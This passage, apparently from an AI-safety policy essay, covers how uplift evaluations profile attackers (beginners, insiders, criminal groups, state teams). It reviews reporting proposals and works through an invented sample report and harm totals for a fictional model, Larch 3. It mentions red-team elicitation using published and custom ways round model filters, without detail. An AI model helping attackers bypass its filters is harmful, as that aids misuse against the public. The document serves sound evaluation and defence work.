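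This view may not hold everywhere. On any task that a model completes reliably alone, the least skilled attackers gain most, and the range of such tasks is growing. Amateurs are also far more numerous, which is why low-tier attackers account for most of the added harm in Anterola and colleagues' totals. The view is most plausible for gains per attacker, in attacks where access or equipment is scarce. No trial has yet compared amateurs and capable groups using the same agent, so the view rests on a few cases and on arithmetic like that in the tables above.

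### Should the tiers change as models improve?

One response is to move attackers to a higher tier as their tools improve, so that an amateur with a strong agent counts as OC3. That would help someone planning a defence, who needs to know which attacks to expect, but it would make an uplift calculation misleading. In the first table, the amateur's baseline would rise from 1% to 50%, and the measured uplift would fall from 59 points to 10, even though the model and the person were the same.

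Keeping the tiers fixed and updating the map avoids this, but the map goes out of date quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold a year, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Each point on the map therefore needs a date, a model version and a token budget. Anterola and colleagues call for the same details in cyber thresholds, because a model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens may succeed with more.

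Some of the tier definitions also need revising, because headcount no longer indicates how much computer work an attacker can do. It still matters for tasks that need people, such as bribing an employee or running a laboratory in shifts. A revised tier would count people for those tasks and list computing budget and access to models separately.

The starting profile is also becoming harder to observe, because a criminal who has always worked with AI may never have hired the partners that an earlier criminal would have needed. For such people, "before AI" can only mean what they could do today without a stated set of AI tools.

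## What should an uplift report say about the attacker?

An uplift figure is hard to interpret unless readers know whose chance of success rose, which tools that attacker already had, and how hard the evaluators worked to get help from the model. Developers publish some of this in the model reports (also called system cards) that accompany new models. Several groups have proposed what these reports should include, but no proposal covers everything a reader would need to know about the attacker.

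### Describing the attacker and the comparison

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has the most detailed checklist. They wrote it for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and civil society. A developer that follows it explains which threat model each test is relevant to, and which results would rule a dangerous capability in or out. The developer also describes the people whose scores it compares with the model's, including how it recruited them, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's. If it has no human comparison group, it explains why and offers another point of comparison. Without these details, readers can't tell how expert the humans were when a developer claims that a model is "above human average".

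McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to report what evidence would overturn their conclusion, whether they wrote this down before testing, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed. Disagreement matters most when the panel is small. For example, three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, and their average rating matched none of their individual ratings.

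STREAM is mainly for benchmarks and has only preliminary guidance on uplift trials. Its checklist has one item for the threat model and none for the attacker's money, team or time. Even a developer that names several kinds of attacker may not measure uplift for each one. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model from Meta, covers two outcomes: medium-impact weapons spreading to people of low or moderate skill, and high-impact biological weapons spreading to highly skilled people. Meta assessed both with the same tests of knowledge and experimental design. These tests scored the model alone, so they can't show which group would gain more from using it.

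Chan and colleagues recommend reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise. They also recommend measuring five kinds of help individually: finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovering from failure. They treat insiders as a separate group because insiders can bypass identity checks and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective against them.

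*Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* (RAND, 2026) draws on RAND's own evaluations to show how decisions about defining, running, scoring and documenting a test of an AI agent change what its result implies about risk. Evaluators often leave these decisions unstated, including which attacker they have in mind.

### Fixing the profile before the test

Zhang proposes that a developer's safety policy profile each attacker using all six attributes, and that every model report explain how the tests reflected those profiles. An independent auditor would check the policy whenever the developer changed the profiles, and check the tests at each major release. Zhang modelled this on ISO 9001, an international quality management standard under which outside auditors certify organisations every three years. The auditor would also put the profiles and results in a public registry,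 arranged by attribute and tier so that anyone could see which attackers nobody had tested.

Economists already register trials in a similar way, recording their plans before they know the results. The timing matters because a developer that picks its attacker afterwards can make almost any result look acceptable, for example by attributing a large uplift to a kind of attacker that hardly exists.

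An audit of this kind would check that a developer had described its attackers and tested for them, but not that it had chosen the right ones. A developer that registered only lone novices could pass every audit, although the gap would be visible in the registry. Auditors would also need to agree on the tiers, and several codes in Zhang's worked examples conflict with the definitions, so better coding rules should probably come before certification.

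*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes 33 recommendations for trials with human participants. Among other things, it recommends that researchers choose their subgroups in advance, including by existing skill and experience with AI, and calculate whether the trial is large enough to compare them. Any comparison they think of later should be labeled exploratory. The guidelines also tie the strength of a claim to how far outsiders can check it. The lowest level is disclosing the methods, followed by sharing the data and code, independent verification, and replication by others. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines makes studies better.

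### What official rules require

The official guidance that comes closest to recommending reporting by attacker is NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a voluntary draft that the US standards agency published in January 2025. NIST asks developers to write "threat profiles" before they train a model. Each profile describes the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks the model could help with and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organisation and a state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways. Developers then assess the risk for each profile against the tools its attackers already have, and record the tests they ran and the results. A developer that followed the draft would have most of the material for a table of uplift by attacker, but the draft doesn't specify how finely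 to divide attackers by skill and money.

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary code of practice to meet their duties under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code is most explicit about attackers in its part on theft, which requires developers to specify whom their security should stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. For misuse, developers must write "appropriate" risk scenarios, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and define measurable tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities, but those three measures don't mention attackers. Developers must also tell the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that would change. A developer could state there, for example, that its reasoning holds for novices using a public service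 but not for a criminal group with the model's weights.

Zhang cites two state laws on AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, as signs that governments are starting to require safety policies and disclosures about evaluations. Zhang says governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks without prescribing technical methods. Zhang presents the attacker profile as an addition to the documents developers publish, and cites no provision in either law that requires one.

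### A sample report

The proposals fit on one page. The example below is for an invented model, Larch 3, and all its figures are invented too.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Larch 3, version of 12 October 2026 |
| Planned release | Public service with filters |
| Task | Take over a practice copy of a 200-person company's network, which has automatic monitoring but no live security team |
| Baseline tools | Web search, ordinary hacking tools and open-weight models released before September 2026 |
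| Registered before testing | The four profiles, the task and the definition of success |
| Trigger for more safeguards | More than $200 million of added harm a year |

| Profile | Success without Larch 3 | Success with Larch 3 | Uplift and interval | Elicitation effort | Release condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone beginner: no security training, $1,000, one week | 2% | 30% | 28 points (18 to 38) | Ordinary prompts and published ways round the filters; $200 of model use | Public service, filters on | Measured: 200 people |
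| Insider: the same, plus an employee's account | 10% | 50% | 40 points (20 to 56) | As for the beginner | Public service, filters on | Measured: 80 people |
| Criminal group: ten professionals, $1 million, three months | 40% | 55% | 15 points (0 to 30, experts' range) | Custom software and new ways round the filters; $50,000 of model use | Public service, filters bypassed | Extrapolated from 12 three-person teams working for two weeks |
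| State team: 100 specialists, $10 million, one year | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Stolen weights | Untested |

Half the people in each measured row had Larch 3. Those rows give 95% confidence intervals, which reflect only chance variation in who took part. The criminal group's range is a judgement about how far results for small teams apply to a larger group with more time, so it shouldn't be called a 95% interval.

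Under the trial guidelines, researchers should be able to state a finding in one sentence that names the people and task, the kind of access, the size of the effect with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the first row, that sentence might be: "Among beginners attacking the practice network, a week's access to Larch 3 with filters on raised the success rate by an estimated 28 percentage points (18 to 38), compared with the listed baseline tools." The guidelines also include a warning that other settings need further evidence. Researchers can't truthfully write such a sentence about the criminal group, because nobody ran a trial on such groups.

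The table also does not show that insiders gain more than beginners. The two estimates differ by 12 points, but the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 32. To rank the two groups, a developer would need a larger trial designed for that comparison.

### Matching the effort to the attacker

The sample report gives the criminal group far more elicitation than the beginner or the insider, because a serious attacker would also spend money and skill on getting help from the model. If evaluators spent only $200 on model use for the criminal group's row, they would probably underestimate its success, since success rates on AISI's cyber tasks rise with the token budget. Letting specialists build custom software for the beginner's row would be the opposite mistake, because the result would describe a beginner with a team of specialists.

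The comparison group needs the same budget. If teams with Larch 3 can spend $50,000 on using it, teams without it should have $50,000 for other tools or hired help. Otherwise, the trial measures the combined effect of the money and the model.

Skill is harder to match because beginners can use methods that experts publish. NIST therefore tells developers to consider what may become public about defeating their safeguards. In the sample report, the beginners could use any published method, so their row would need a new test once a better method was published, even if Larch 3 had not changed.

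Zhang adds that people need time to get used to a test environment. If the participants standing in for a patient attacker get only two days, much of what evaluators measure may be participants learning where things are. Evaluators should also explain how the software or laboratory they provide compares with what the attacker would have.

Developers often cannot match the effort of a well-funded attacker. When a red team is weaker than the attacker it represents, NIST suggests compensating by giving the team more access to the model or dividing a hard task into easier pieces. The developer should consider any remaining gap when interpreting the result. The European Commission's chapter requires a safety margin that accounts for possible under-elicitation, among other uncertainties. If the baseline is sound, a test with too little elicitation gives a minimum for uplift, and the developer should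 report the result as a minimum.

Testing every model with as much effort as possible helps to show what the strongest users could do and protects against wrong guesses about attackers' skill. NIST advises evaluators to maximise performance. But a developer that applied the result to everyone might impose strict controls to stop beginners from doing something that only experts can get the model to do. Running one maximum-effort test and then adjusting the effort for each row would avoid this, but it would cost more.

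### Objections to separate rows

A developer doesn't need to test every cell in the table. Four profiles and the five kinds of help that Chan and colleagues list make 20 cells, and three release conditions would make 60, which is more trials than most developers could run. A developer choosing whether to open a public service can leave out the figures for open weights until it considers releasing the weights. It can also mark a cell "untested", which is more informative than leaving out the attacker.

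Developers could also share baselines. The results of the group working without AI do not depend on which model is under test, so several developers could use them if they set the same task and recruited similar people. The next developer to test beginners on the practice network would then need 100 people instead of 200. But people recruited at different times may differ in ways that random assignment would have evened out, and someone would have to repeat the baseline as freely available tools improved.

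A developer who cuts rows from the table should keep attackers who would gain in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum warns that AI agents using biological tools may make biological capabilities more accessible, more scalable or more sophisticated. Greater accessibility matters most for beginners, and greater sophistication probably matters most for experts, so a table with only one of these groups would miss part of the risk.

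More rows also raise the chance of a false alarm, and a developer could publish the reassuring rows and drop the rest. If AI has no effect on any of four attackers, and researchers test each row separately at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. At the 0.5% level preferred in the trial guidelines, it is about 2%. Registration helps with both problems, provided that the developer has to publish every registered row, including those it never tested. But a developer could still run private trials first and register only the profiles that did well, so an auditor would also need access to internal records.

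The worry about false precision is well founded. The trial guidelines cite research on the social and behavioural sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original study, but only 34% closely matched its numbers. When researchers repeated studies with new participants, the effects were typically less than half as large. If uplift trials are similar, readers should trust the direction of the effect in a row more than its size. This is a reason to round figures and print intervals, but not to pool the rows, because a pooled figure has the same uncertainty plus uncertainty about the mix of attackers.

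Attackers might also learn from the published table which of them would gain most. How much this matters depends on the field. A criminal group can test a public model within hours, so it would learn little from a published figure for groups like it. Trying out a biological attack is slow and risky, so a published figure showing that the model helped a certain kind of team could be much more useful to attackers. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers withhold sensitive details from the public, give them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and include a statement from that body in the model report. For a biological test, the public version could keep the profiles, the elicitation effort and the type of evidence, but say only whether each row reached the trigger instead of giving percentages. Outsiders could then see which attackers the developer had considered,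 though they could not check the size of the uplift.

### From four rows to one decision

A developer has a row for each of four attacker profiles but usually has to make one decision about release. It could base that decision on the worst credible profile and add safeguards if any plausible attacker exceeds a limit. Or it could add up the expected harm from all the attackers and compare the total with the limit. NIST asks developers to estimate likelihood and impact for each threat profile and to consider how many malicious actors exist. Developers can use this information for either method.

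For Larch 3, suppose that the number of attempts stays the same and that the harm per success is as follows.

| Profile | Attempts a year | Harm per success | Added harm, best estimate | Added harm, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 1,000 | $0.1 million | $28 million | $38 million |
| Insiders | 50 | $0.5 million | $10 million | $14 million |
| Criminal groups | 200 | $4 million | $120 million | $240 million |
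| State teams | 5 | $50 million | Unknown | $100 million |

The high estimates use the top of each uplift range. State teams have no measured range, but if specialists are confident that these teams already succeed at least 60% of the time, AI can raise their success rate by at most 40 percentage points. That would mean up to two extra successes a year and $100 million of harm.

Under the worst-profile method, Larch 3 needs more safeguards because the high estimate for criminal groups is over the $200 million limit. The best estimates for the three rows that have them add up to $158 million, which is under the limit. Including state teams could raise the total to as much as $258 million, so whether it exceeds the limit depends on a row that nobody has tested. Leaving that row out of the sum would treat its harm as zero. Adding all four high estimates would give $392 million, which is probably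 too pessimistic because they are unlikely to all be right. A simulation that draws a value from each range would give a better estimate of the total.

The developer can also use the rows to choose a safeguard. Blocking every beginner would remove most of the extra successes but only $28 million of harm. The high estimate for criminal groups would still exceed the limit, and the total could reach $230 million. Identity checks that halved the harm from criminal groups would lower their high estimate to $120 million and the largest possible total to $198 million, so Larch 3 would pass by either method. Average uplift per attempt across beginners, insiders and criminal groups is about 26 points, close to the beginners' 28, so a developer that saw only this pooled figure might have concentrated on beginners instead.

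Each method can go wrong. If the developer acts on the worst profile, its decision depends on how it divides attackers. If it split the criminal groups into two equal rows, each would have a high estimate of $120 million, and Larch 3 would pass even though the danger was the same. Splitting a row doesn't change the sum. The worst-profile method also has to be limited to "credible" profiles, because anyone can imagine a more dangerous attacker. NIST's advice to base threat profiles on real data, case studies or expert opinion helps define "credible".

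The sum can hide rare disasters. Suppose a fifth kind of attacker makes one attempt every ten years, AI adds one percentage point to the chance of success, and a success does $50 billion of damage. The expected added harm is $50 million a year, less than half the best estimate for criminal groups. Many people would still worry much more about the $50 billion attack, since society can recover from steady ransomware attacks far more easily than from a catastrophe. The sum also requires an estimate of how often people will try, which for biological attacks is close to guesswork.

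Summed harm therefore seems the better guide for frequent attacks with limited damage, such as fraud and most ransomware. For attacks that could kill very large numbers of people, developers should act on the worst credible profile, even if they don't know how many such attackers exist. A developer can also require a model to pass both tests. The European Commission's chapter has a similar structure. Developers must determine that each identified risk and the overall risk are acceptable, although the chapter separates risks by type of harm, not type of attacker.

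### When one number is enough

Some decisions need only one row. A developer can test whether a new filter works against beginners by comparing their uplift before and after adding it, without testing a criminal group. One row can also be enough to decide whether to add safeguards. If the beginners' row alone had exceeded the limit for Larch 3, the developer could have held back the release at once, though it would have needed the other rows to choose the safeguards.

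A single number can also cover every attacker if it is a maximum. Suppose evaluators match the effort of each of the four attacker profiles, and the top of the uplift range is no more than one percentage point for any of them. If even a one-point gain for all four would add very little harm, the developer can report "at most one point for any profile tested" and release the model. It would still have to list the profiles so readers could tell whether the maximum covered a state team or only beginners.
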